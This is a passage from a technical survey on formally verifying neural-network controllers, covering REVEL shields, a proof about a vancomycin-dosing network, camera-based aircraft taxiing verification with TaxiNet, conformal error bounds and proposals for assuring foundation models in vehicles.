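On the track, the training examples came from a planner that avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle, so more examples of that kind could not have taught the networks to keep the vehicles apart. DSE could teach them this because the safety rule supplied the missing information.

The networks in three of the four problems had fewer than 9,000 weights each, and their programs ran for 15 to 20 steps. Training took from under an hour to about 13 hours. The researchers also used networks with over two million weights, but only in short artificial programs.

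### Learning the model or the certificate

Anderson and colleagues listed REVEL's fixed, hand-written model as a limitation. Other researchers have tried to learn the model from data. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Cohen and Belta that learns how the system moves, then uses this to build barrier functions that certify the controller. Any guarantee then depends on the learned model's accuracy, including in situations that were rare in the data.

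A network can also learn the certificate itself. Training tests such a certificate only on sampled trajectories, so it may be wrong elsewhere. Some methods use a solver to search for states where the certificate fails, then retrain the network on those states. Marzari and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that verifies learned barrier and Lyapunov functions. Proving a learned certificate correct therefore requires verifying a network, which REVEL was designed to avoid.

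Methods that don't provide a proof have been used on more complex machines. According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers have used temporal-logic rules to steer diffusion models, including one that guided a real four-legged robot. The rules make compliant behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it.

### Has the burden of proof only moved?

Marzari and colleagues warn that neurosymbolic designs still need verifying, and this applies to REVEL. The developer no longer has to prove anything about the network, but must show that the model covers everything the real system can do, that the safety property is the right one and that the starting controller is safe. The policy also needs the current state as input. The VIPER tree for Atari Pong, for example, used the ball's position and speed, and its robustness proof does not cover large errors in extracting them from the image.

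Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation, because without one "there is no way to know which actions are allowed". But the model can be rough. The water-tank shield, for example, needs limits on the flow but no model of how the heater uses energy. Bastani and colleagues add that engineers already have models of the dynamics for most real robots.

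Whether REVEL reduces the work of verification depends on the alternative. It requires less work than a closed-loop proof about a network, like the one for HorizontalCAS. Both need a model of the environment, but REVEL's proof is about a much simpler controller.

REVEL's proof depends on bounds on how the environment can behave, which are easier to set when the physics is well understood. Engineers can measure the greatest flow through a pipe and add a margin. They can't bound a patient's response to a drug in the same way, so REVEL couldn't produce a useful proof there, however good its network was.

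As with the Simplex monitors, retraining the network requires no new proof. But if the brakes wear more than the model allows, someone has to correct the model and prove the controller safe again, even though the network hasn't changed.

The objection about small problems is stronger. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small settings with discrete states and actions. REVEL extended shields to continuous control in 2020, but most of its simple test problems still took hours of proof work. A robot with dozens of lidar readings would need a model of how all of them change as it moves, and a symbolic controller that can use them. Manganaris and colleagues find that programmatic policies have so far handled grid worlds, two-dimensional cars and quadrotors, and simulated walking or running, and list more complex environments as a remaining challenge.

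## Vancomycert: an antibiotic-dosing proof without a time limit

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neural network dosing an antibiotic never lets the drug's concentration in the blood exceed a ceiling, however long treatment lasts. The proof assumes that the patient's body responds to the drug according to a simple equation.

Hospitals use the antibiotic vancomycin to treat severe infections. Too little may fail to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours. It was trained on simulated patients with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

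### The drug model

The one-compartment model treats the body as a single, well-mixed container of volume $V$. A swallowed dose enters the blood at a rate set by the absorption constant $k_a$. The body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, set by the elimination constant $k_e$. At time $t$ after a dose $D$, the concentration is

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right).$$

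The concentration rises at first, peaks and then falls. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the time of the peak:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}.$$

Take an invented patient with $k_a = 1.0$ per hour, $k_e = 0.1$ per hour and a volume of 50 litres. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the case study.) The peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and a dose of 1,000 mg adds

$$\frac{1000 \times 1.0}{50 \times 0.9}\left(e^{-0.256}-e^{-2.56}\right) \approx 15.5 \text{ mg/L}.$$

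After 12 hours, 6.7 mg/L of this is still in the blood, so repeated doses build up. Sirman and colleagues calculate the total by adding the curves of the separate doses. This sum is exact, because in their model the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. They call it an over-approximation, on the grounds that the body removes more drug when the concentration is higher.

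### The largest safe dose

Let $c$ be the concentration when a dose is due, $f(c)$ the dose the network chooses and $C_{safe}$ the ceiling. The drug already in the blood can only decrease from then on, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. The dose is therefore safe if

$$c + C(f(c),\,t^*) \leq C_{safe}.$$

Suppose the invented patient's concentration is 8 mg/L and the ceiling is 20 mg/L. The dose can raise the concentration by at most 12 mg/L, so the maximum dose is $1000 \times 12/15.5$, or about 775 mg. At 15 mg/L the maximum dose falls to about 323 mg, and at 20 mg/L it is zero.

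The rule is slightly cautious because the body will have cleared some of the original 8 mg/L by the time the new dose peaks. After 775 mg, the total concentration would reach about 18.3 mg/L.

Once $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V$ are fixed, the peak is a constant times the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output. Marabou, like most network verifiers, accepts only linear conditions.

### From one dose to any number

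Sirman and colleagues proved the rest by induction over doses in Rocq, a proof assistant that, like KeYmaera X, checks each step of a proof. The condition keeps the concentration below the ceiling after the first dose. If the concentration has stayed below the ceiling up to some later dose, the condition keeps it there after that dose too.

This needs every earlier dose to be past its peak, so the interval between doses must be at least $t^*$. For the invented patient, 12 hours is easily enough. The proof takes about 1,200 lines and covers every moment between doses.

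The theorem allows a patient to start treatment with vancomycin already in the blood, but its total includes only the doses given afterwards. Suppose the invented patient starts at 18 mg/L and the network always gives the largest dose the condition allows. The first dose is about 129 mg. Twelve hours later, the formula includes only the 0.9 mg/L left from that dose and allows another 1,236 mg. It leaves out the 5.4 mg/L left from before treatment, so the real concentration would reach about 24 mg/L.

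A controller that used a measured concentration would avoid this, because a blood test detects all of the drug. Adding the original drug to the theorem's total should also work, since the amount of that drug only decreases and the same induction applies.

### One specification for both tools

The Rocq proof holds for any function $f$ that satisfies the condition and never gives a negative dose. Marabou must verify that this particular network meets both requirements. VerSAILLE divides the work similarly, but its developers joined the two results by hand. Sirman and colleagues used Vehicle, a language in which engineers write the network's specification once. Vehicle then translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for Rocq.

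Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) designed the Vehicle language to close what they call the embedding gap. Doctors describe a patient in degrees, kilograms and years, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers without units. A proof about the patient and a check of the network may therefore refer to different quantities. In Vehicle, engineers state the property in ordinary units and include the rescaling formula, and the software works out the query for the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Vehicle as the only existing attempt to support this in a programming language.

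Vehicle's type checker would still not detect an error if someone confused the original and rescaled inputs in the vancomycin specification, because both have the same type, a list of five real numbers.

The exponentials in the peak formula are usually irrational, so engineers give Vehicle upper and lower bounds for each one, and Rocq checks the bounds. The specification must combine them so that it never underestimates the peak:

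- If $k_a > k_e$, both the fraction and the bracket in the formula are positive. The safe choice is the upper bound for $e^{-k_e t^*}$ and the lower bound for $e^{-k_a t^*}$.
- If $k_a < k_e$, both are negative, and the safe choice is the reverse.

The preprint's explanation swaps these two cases. It describes the fraction as negative when $k_e < k_a$, but $k_a - k_e$ is then positive, as in the invented example, where it is 0.9. The specification in the appendix states the cases correctly, so the mistake does not affect the check.

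### What Marabou checked

The network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output, the dose. It has about 9,000 weights, fewer than one ACAS Xu network. A rule-based controller generated the training data by treating 50 simulated patients for 24 days, which gave about 2,400 examples.

The condition has to hold for every combination of inputs in these ranges:

| Input | Range |
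|---|---|
| Vancomycin concentration | 0 to the ceiling |
| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) describe the same case study in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* and report that the network passed. They also used the specification in training, where Vehicle turns it into a penalty for breaking the condition. Neither paper gives Marabou's run time.

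Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities in its queries, so the researchers had to change the property. Up to 99% of the ceiling, the total must stay strictly below it. In the last 1%, the dose must be less than 0.001, which the proof counts as zero. A real dosing device would have to round such doses down to zero for the proof to apply exactly.

The Rocq proof holds for any positive $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V$, provided $k_a$ and $k_e$ differ and the doses are far enough apart. But each Marabou check covers only one set of values. The file that Daggitt and colleagues exported to Rocq has $k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, a volume of 10, a ceiling of 30 and a dosing interval of 2, all without units. If the time unit is an hour, half the drug would leave the blood in about 12 minutes, but real vancomycin takes hours. Less than 1% of a dose's peak would remain when the next dose was due, so the doses would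 hardly build up.

The command printed in the same paper swaps the values of $k_a$ and $k_e$. This is probably a misprint, but a check run with the printed values would calculate a peak 22% lower, so a network could pass while giving doses up to 29% too large for the patient in the exported file.

### What Rocq takes on trust

The exported Rocq file treats the network as an unknown function and states Marabou's result as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The final theorem therefore depends on Marabou and Vehicle as well as Rocq. Sirman and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the theorem.

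Daggitt and colleagues argue that bringing the whole network into a proof assistant is impractical. Earlier attempts supported only three kinds of network operation and had trouble with larger networks. Daggitt and colleagues also think a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant is unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small.

Daggitt and colleagues' own appendix appears to contain a translation error, in another example where a network steers a car in a crosswind. The car's position $x$, in metres, should be rescaled to $(x+4)/8$ before it reaches the network. The files exported for two other proof assistants, Agda and Imandra, have this formula, but the Rocq file has no brackets around $x+4$, so by the usual order of operations it computes $x + 4/8$. At 2 metres, the network would receive 2.5 instead of 0.75, and the axiom would describe inputs that Marabou had not checked.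 Daggitt and colleagues argue that their translation preserves meaning, but their argument covers an intermediate language and not the last step, which writes the Rocq text. The exported vancomycin file does not use this formula.

Another risk is that someone retrains the network and keeps using the old result. Vehicle stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the network file that Marabou checked, so it can detect whether the file has changed. If it has, only the network check has to run again, as with VerSAILLE.

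Proof certificates could remove the need to trust Marabou. When Marabou finds no counterexample, it can record why each case is impossible, usually as a set of linear conditions that add up to a contradiction. For example, $x + y \leq 1$, $x \geq 1$ and $y \geq 1$ together implies $2 \leq 1$. A checker needs only arithmetic to confirm the contradiction, even though finding the right combination of conditions may take a long search. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) built a checker for Marabou's certificates and proved it correct in Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect such checkers to Vehicle, which would let a proof assistant replace the axiom with a checked result.

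### A safe dose can be useless

Even with perfect tools, the theorem would establish only that the concentration stays under the ceiling. A network that always chose a dose of 0.0005 would pass every check but leave the patient untreated. Its doses are positive, as the specification requires, but the proof treats them as zero.

Sirman and colleagues wanted to show that a trained network could satisfy the specification, not to find the best doses. They did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, even simulated ones.

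The ceiling may also be the wrong measure of safety. Doctors often look at total exposure, the concentration added up over 24 hours, and aim for 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Exposure above this range is associated with kidney injury. If the ceiling of 30 in the exported file means 30 mg/L, a patient could stay at 28 mg/L all day without exceeding it, but the exposure would be 672 mg·h/L, which is above the target range.

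A lower ceiling can prevent effective treatment. With the invented patient's ceiling of 20 mg/L, a network that always gave the largest permitted dose would settle at about 800 mg every 12 hours. The daily exposure would be 320 mg·h/L, and reaching 400 would take 1,000 mg per dose, raising the peak to about 23 mg/L. A specification for this patient would need a minimum exposure and either a different ceiling or smaller, more frequent doses. Because exposure depends on a sequence of doses, a minimum would be harder than a ceiling to reduce to a condition on one decision.

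### From the equation to a patient

The model assumes patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. If the invented patient received the permitted 775 mg through a one-hour drip, the concentration would reach about 22 mg/L, above the ceiling of 20 mg/L. This should be fairly easy to correct, because the peak from a drip is also proportional to the dose and the condition would stay linear. Someone would still have to revise the proof.

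Uncertainty about the patient is harder to deal with. The proof assumes that $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V$ are known and constant, but an infection or the drug itself can damage the kidneys during treatment. If $k_e$ fell from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour, a 775 mg oral dose would raise the invented patient's concentration from 8 to about 21.7 mg/L. The network's inputs include no measure of kidney function.

The volume also varies with age and weight in the training simulation, but the verified property uses a fixed volume because a variable one would make the condition non-linear.

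One solution would be to check the network against the worst values in a range. The peak is highest when the volume is smallest and $k_a/k_e$ is largest, so a single Marabou check with those values could cover every patient in the range. This would require an extra Rocq proof that these are the worst values, and the dosing interval would have to be long enough for every patient. Most patients would also receive less of the drug than they safely could.

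The concentration may be unknown when a dose is due. *Individualized Dosing Dynamics via Neural Eigen Decomposition* (2023) notes that vancomycin blood tests are often infrequent and irregular. Between tests, the controller would have to estimate the concentration. If that estimate could be 3 mg/L too low, the specification would need an extra 3 mg/L of margin below the ceiling.

Some patients also fall outside the checked ranges. A normal white-cell count can be well below 7,500, so a patient could leave the range by recovering. The theorem does not cover the dose the network would then choose.

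### The clinical evidence still needed

Dosing software that keeps people in charge already has some clinical evidence. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 155 adults at two Belgian hospitals. In one group, pharmacists used software that combined a drug model with each patient's age, weight, blood tests and a measure of kidney function. Between 48 and 72 hours after treatment began, 72.4% of this group had the target vancomycin exposure, compared with 47.3% under usual care.

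Better exposure did not visibly reduce kidney injuries, which affected seven patients in each group. The trial was too small to settle the question. If about 9% of patients suffer kidney injury under usual care, a trial would need roughly 480 patients per group to have 80% power to detect a reduction by half.

The trial also shows how much real patients vary. They weighed between 41 and 141 kg, and about a tenth had febrile neutropenia (fever with too few white blood cells) or a similar infection with weakened immunity. One patient under usual care had a vancomycin concentration of 80.6 mg/L a day after the starting dose, and staff believed the blood sample had been drawn correctly.

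Before a trial of Vancomycert, researchers would need to build a model of intravenous vancomycin and compare its predictions with measured concentrations, especially in patients whose kidney function is changing. They would also need to show in simulation that the network treats infections effectively. Old patient records could help test the drug model, but using them to estimate survival under the network would raise the same problems as in the sepsis studies. The network could then recommend doses for clinicians to approve. After that, a randomized trial could compare cures, deaths and kidney injuries under the network with those under the best existing dosing software.

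## Cameras and foundation models: when the symbols are learned

Vancomycert's proof assumes that the controller is given the drug concentration, which a blood test can measure. The collision-avoidance and braking proofs also assume a known distance, speed or heading. If the sensor is a camera, a neural network has to estimate those quantities from pixels, and the proof applies only if the estimates are good enough.

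Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the network's estimate as

$$y = g(x) + v,$$

where $x$ is the true state, $g(x)$ is the quantity the controller needs, such as a distance, and $v$ is the error. If engineers know that $v$ never exceeds some bound, they can use the older methods to prove the system safe for every error up to that bound. For the braking vehicle in earlier sections, an error of up to 5 m just means braking 5 m sooner.

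The error is hard to bound because it depends on everything in the picture, including shadows, glare and dirt on the lens. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), a study of landing by camera, describes the lack of a mathematical model linking an aircraft's position to its camera images as a central challenge.

An error in a symbol such as "pedestrian" may be all-or-nothing. If the network misses someone, a planner can reason correctly from the resulting list of objects and still drive into that person.

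### Proving TaxiNet safe with generated images

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. From images taken by a camera on the right wing, it estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and the heading error $\theta$. A simple formula then sets the steering angle. Several studies use

$$\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta,$$

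with angles in degrees, so an aircraft 5 m to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees to the left. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested in 30-second simulated runs. The proofs below use a much looser requirement, staying on a runway that extends 10 m to each side.

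Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has about $10^{308}$ possible versions, and nobody can write down which of them look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as which centreline dashes are visible. Joining the GAN to a small version of TaxiNet gives one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

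The team then used the same cell-by-cell method as the HorizontalCAS proof, with 16,384 cells of positions and headings. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. If it starts near the edge and points outward, the analysis can't rule out that it leaves the runway before reaching that region.

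The proof covers only images that the GAN can generate. The GAN learned from 10,000 simulator images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway. Sydney Katz and colleagues measured how closely it could reproduce each of them, but that test can't detect conditions missing from the training images, such as rain. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs by a fifth, because images at the extremes had visible flaws. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two further simplifications: the proof used simplified versions of the original colour camera images, which measured 200 by 360 pixels, and a simpler network replaced the first GAN.

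### Estimating the risk from TaxiNet's mistakes

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the full-size TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake. These are the counts for heading, from 11,108 images:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
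|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, when the aircraft points straight ahead, the network estimates "left" 30% of the time, and the controller usually responds by turning right. The aircraft then points right, and there is an 11% chance that the network estimates "left" again. A second right turn would exceed the model's 35-degree heading limit. Across all possible outcomes of the first two decisions, the chance of breaking the limit is about 1%. Because the model has only three headings and five positions, this figure is more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the risk to a real aircraft.

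The program PRISM does this calculation for longer runs in a fraction of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images likely to mislead the network, in which case the system takes another picture. About 82% of images passed, and the network was more accurate on those (76% for heading, up from 70%). The calculated risk of failure also fell.

The method uses only the network's mistakes, so it works for a network of any size. But it assumes that the test images represent the conditions of use. It also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which is as unrealistic here as it was for the corridor robot's lidar. Under the model, the probability of three rejected images in a row is about 0.6%, but glare on the lens could easily spoil all three. The probabilities are also estimates, and the team could compute confidence intervals for the overall risk only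 up to four steps.

### Faster steering and worst-case errors

The GAN-based proof assumed that the controller updates the steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the analysis with faster updates and then with continuous steering.

| Updates per second | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

For continuous steering, the analysis replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which existing tools for differential equations can analyse. The result is sound only if the margin covers every output the real network could produce there. The network verifiers couldn't settle whether it did in about 80% of cells, and they found a few cells where it didn't. Widening the margins by 10% still left 83% of cells unsettled, so the continuous result is provisional.

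In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) avoided modelling images by measuring a taxiing network's errors on simulated test images. They chose bounds that covered a given share of those errors, then assumed the worst possible error within the bounds at every moment. Under this assumption, an aircraft starting on the centreline stayed on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds covered up to 99.68% of the test errors.

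The 99.68% figure is the share of images with errors within the bounds, not the share of safe runs. If a run used 20 independent images, about 6% of runs would include an error outside the bounds, although a single large error might do no harm. At 99.7% coverage the controller failed, but the analysis found other steering formulas that remained safe. An engineer could use this to choose a controller that tolerates more error without retraining the network.

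### Image generators with physical settings

The two extra inputs to the taxiing GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather or lighting the proof covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, the team behind CLIPPER, built an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026). A range of these inputs corresponds to a range of conditions, much like part of an operational design domain. On unseen taxiway images, the new generator scored 0.904 for structural similarity (1 means identical), compared with 0.855 for the GAN.

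The team tested their verification method on a car that must brake for an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images from an existing GAN, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method settled all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With colour images from the new generator, the method has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Almost all the remaining cells have yet to be analysed.

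The more accurate perception network was harder to verify. With a small network that estimated distance with an average error of 0.38 m, the method proved 120 cells safe in 10 hours. With a larger network of a different type, the error was 0.17 m, but the method proved only 10 cells safe in the same time. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

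Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The same is true of the taxiing GAN.

### Error bounds from recorded runs

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a statistical bound without a model of the camera. It assumes that the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. With $N$ recorded errors, the new one then has a 1 in $N+1$ chance of being the largest. For $N = 19$ that is 5%, so the new error stays within the largest of the 19 with 95% probability. In general, a bound with confidence $1-\alpha$ is the recorded error with rank

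$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest.

A safety proof needs the bound to hold at every step of a run. The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances of failure at each step. With 95% confidence at each of 20 steps, that sum is $20 \times 5\% = 100\%$, which guarantees nothing. For 95% confidence over all 20 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most $5\%/20 = 0.25\%$, which means 99.75% confidence per step. The chance that a new error is larger than every calibration error must then be at most 1 in 400, which requires at least 399 calibration samples for each step. The corridor robot makes ten decisions a second, so a one-minute run has 600 steps and would need at least 11,999 samples for each.

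With exactly 399 samples, the bound is the largest error among them, which may be too large for a useful proof. The 99.75% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the samples are independent, there is about a 37% chance that the bound from a particular set covers less than that share of future errors.

Engineers can avoid the union bound by recording only the largest error in each run. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 95% bound on a whole new run, but one bad moment in a run can raise the bound for every step. Perception errors often depend on the system's position or speed, so Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate bound for each. In tests on a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, these regional bounds gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that varied only with time.

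A closed loop can break the exchangeability assumption. Suppose engineers record TaxiNet's errors while a pilot steers, so the aircraft stays near the centreline. In data from Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network identified the aircraft's position band correctly in 84% of images from the centre, but in only 25% from the far left and 36% from the far right. Once TaxiNet steers, an early mistake can take the aircraft towards the edge, where errors are larger than those in the recordings. Cloned policies fail in the same way when they drift from the expert's states.

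Recording whole runs with the actual controller avoids this problem, but engineers then need new recordings if they change the controller, even if the perception network stays the same. A change in the weather can also invalidate the bound.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

A car in traffic needs to know much more than its position and heading. Foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied collections of data, can recognise many kinds of objects and describe how they relate. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a Foundation Model Assurance Stack for using these models in vehicles and drones without having to verify the models themselves. It is a research agenda, not a working system, and has five main elements:

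- **A symbolic world model.** The foundation model turns sensor data into explicit facts, such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead, moving left".
- **Interface contracts.** A contract for perception states the conditions it assumes and what its output should then satisfy. For example, in daylight with a clean lens, distances might have to be within 5 m. Outside those conditions, the output should be "unknown".
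- **Conformance tests.** Testers vary the objects and events in a scene and check whether the whole system follows explicit rules, such as traffic laws.
- **Compositional proofs.** Engineers prove each component safe under its assumptions, then show that the other components satisfy those assumptions. If the brakes are safe for any distance error up to 5 m, the contract above is enough for them.
- **A verified fallback.** A Simplex monitor hands control to a simpler controller when the assumptions no longer hold.

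Contracts have to be precise for this to work. If the perception system measures distance from the camera but the braking system treats it as distance from the bumper, which is 2 m further forward, both components can pass their own checks and the car will still stop 2 m too late. Zheng and colleagues therefore want contracts to specify coordinate systems, units, timing and uncertainty.

Researchers have demonstrated several of the parts separately. TARGET turns written traffic rules into simulator tests, and SAFE does the same with accident reports. NeuroSymLand builds a symbolic description of the ground before a drone chooses where to land. Other researchers have verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle's motion. RusTReach combines a learned navigation policy with safety checks during operation. For contracts, Zheng and colleagues cite *State-Dependent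 Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which presents the first version of the conformal method described above.

Combining such results into one claim about a whole vehicle is still an open problem. A proof about the brakes and a 95% bound on perception errors are different kinds of evidence, and the combined claim can't be stronger than the bound. Like any runtime monitor, the fallback needs accurate data, so it won't brake for a pedestrian missing from the world model unless a separate sensor detects them.

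### Right decisions from wrong symbols

A network can also learn symbols that don't mean what people think they mean. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a car with the rule

$$\text{stop} = \text{red light} \lor \text{pedestrian}.$$

If the training data record only whether the car should stop, not why, the network may learn to label a pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops every time it should, so neither the training data nor a test of its decisions reveals the mistake.

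The mistake becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and the vehicle drives on. This can happen even though the new rule is correct, and a proof about it could be too. A shield that uses the same symbols would also let the vehicle continue.

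Such errors, called reasoning shortcuts, are possible whenever several meanings of the symbols fit the training data equally well. In another example from Marra and colleagues, a network receives three handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every digit zero.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, so that training penalises the network for identifying a pedestrian as a red light. This requires many more labels, and one attraction of training from rules is avoiding that work. Testers can also check the symbols separately from the decisions. For the car, they would need scenes with a pedestrian and a green light, and would have to check which symbols the network output as well as whether the car stopped.

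### Are explicit symbols worth having?

People already write safety requirements in symbols. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit representations also let people give a system knowledge and inspect how it reaches its conclusions. Symbols can help engineers locate faults. If a car hits a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the pedestrian was missing from the world model or the planner failed to use a correct entry.

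One argument against symbols is that they discard information. A world model might list a person at the kerb as "pedestrian, stationary", while the image shows that the person is looking at a phone and about to step out. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a system can lose information at each boundary between components. Chiatti and colleagues concede that people often have to specify symbolic representations by hand.

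Critics also argue that hand-built structure doesn't scale. Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that exploit more data and computing power tend to beat those that build in human knowledge. Exact reasoning with uncertain symbols can also take exponentially long. Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. Some solvers handle problems with millions of variables, and some approximate methods give guaranteed upper and lower bounds that tighten the longer they run.

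A design can avoid some of this conflict by letting the driving network use the full image and giving the symbols only to a separate safety check. The network could then slow down for the person with the phone, even if the world model had no entry for phones. But the check would still miss any danger that its symbols could not express, so this design improves the driving more than it strengthens the proof.

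### Robot policies that go straight from images to actions

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output the robot's movements. Many have no explicit estimate of the cup's position to which an engineer could attach an error bound or contract. The policy may encode the position in its internal activations, but its designers never defined what any of those activations should mean.

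Engineers can still test the robot's behaviour. By the $3/r$ rule, 300 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This applies only to the mix of instructions, objects and lighting in the trials. Measuring how much of the network the tests activate doesn't solve this. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tests with higher coverage of this kind did not necessarily find more faults.

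World models may allow many more tests. Akinwande and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ward and colleagues on two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in a world model can carry over to real systems. This makes world models useful for finding faults, but a policy that passes every simulated test could still fail in situations the model reproduces badly.

Zheng and colleagues do not want foundation models to control a vehicle or drone directly. They regard verifying a general-purpose model's unrestricted behaviour as a long-term challenge, but think the model can be deployed before that is solved if the surrounding system can keep it safe. A VLA robot, for example, could use a separate sensor and a simple controller to stop its arm when a person comes too close. Engineers could prove that the arm stops in time, but the proof would not show that the robot had understood the instruction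 or picked up the right cup.
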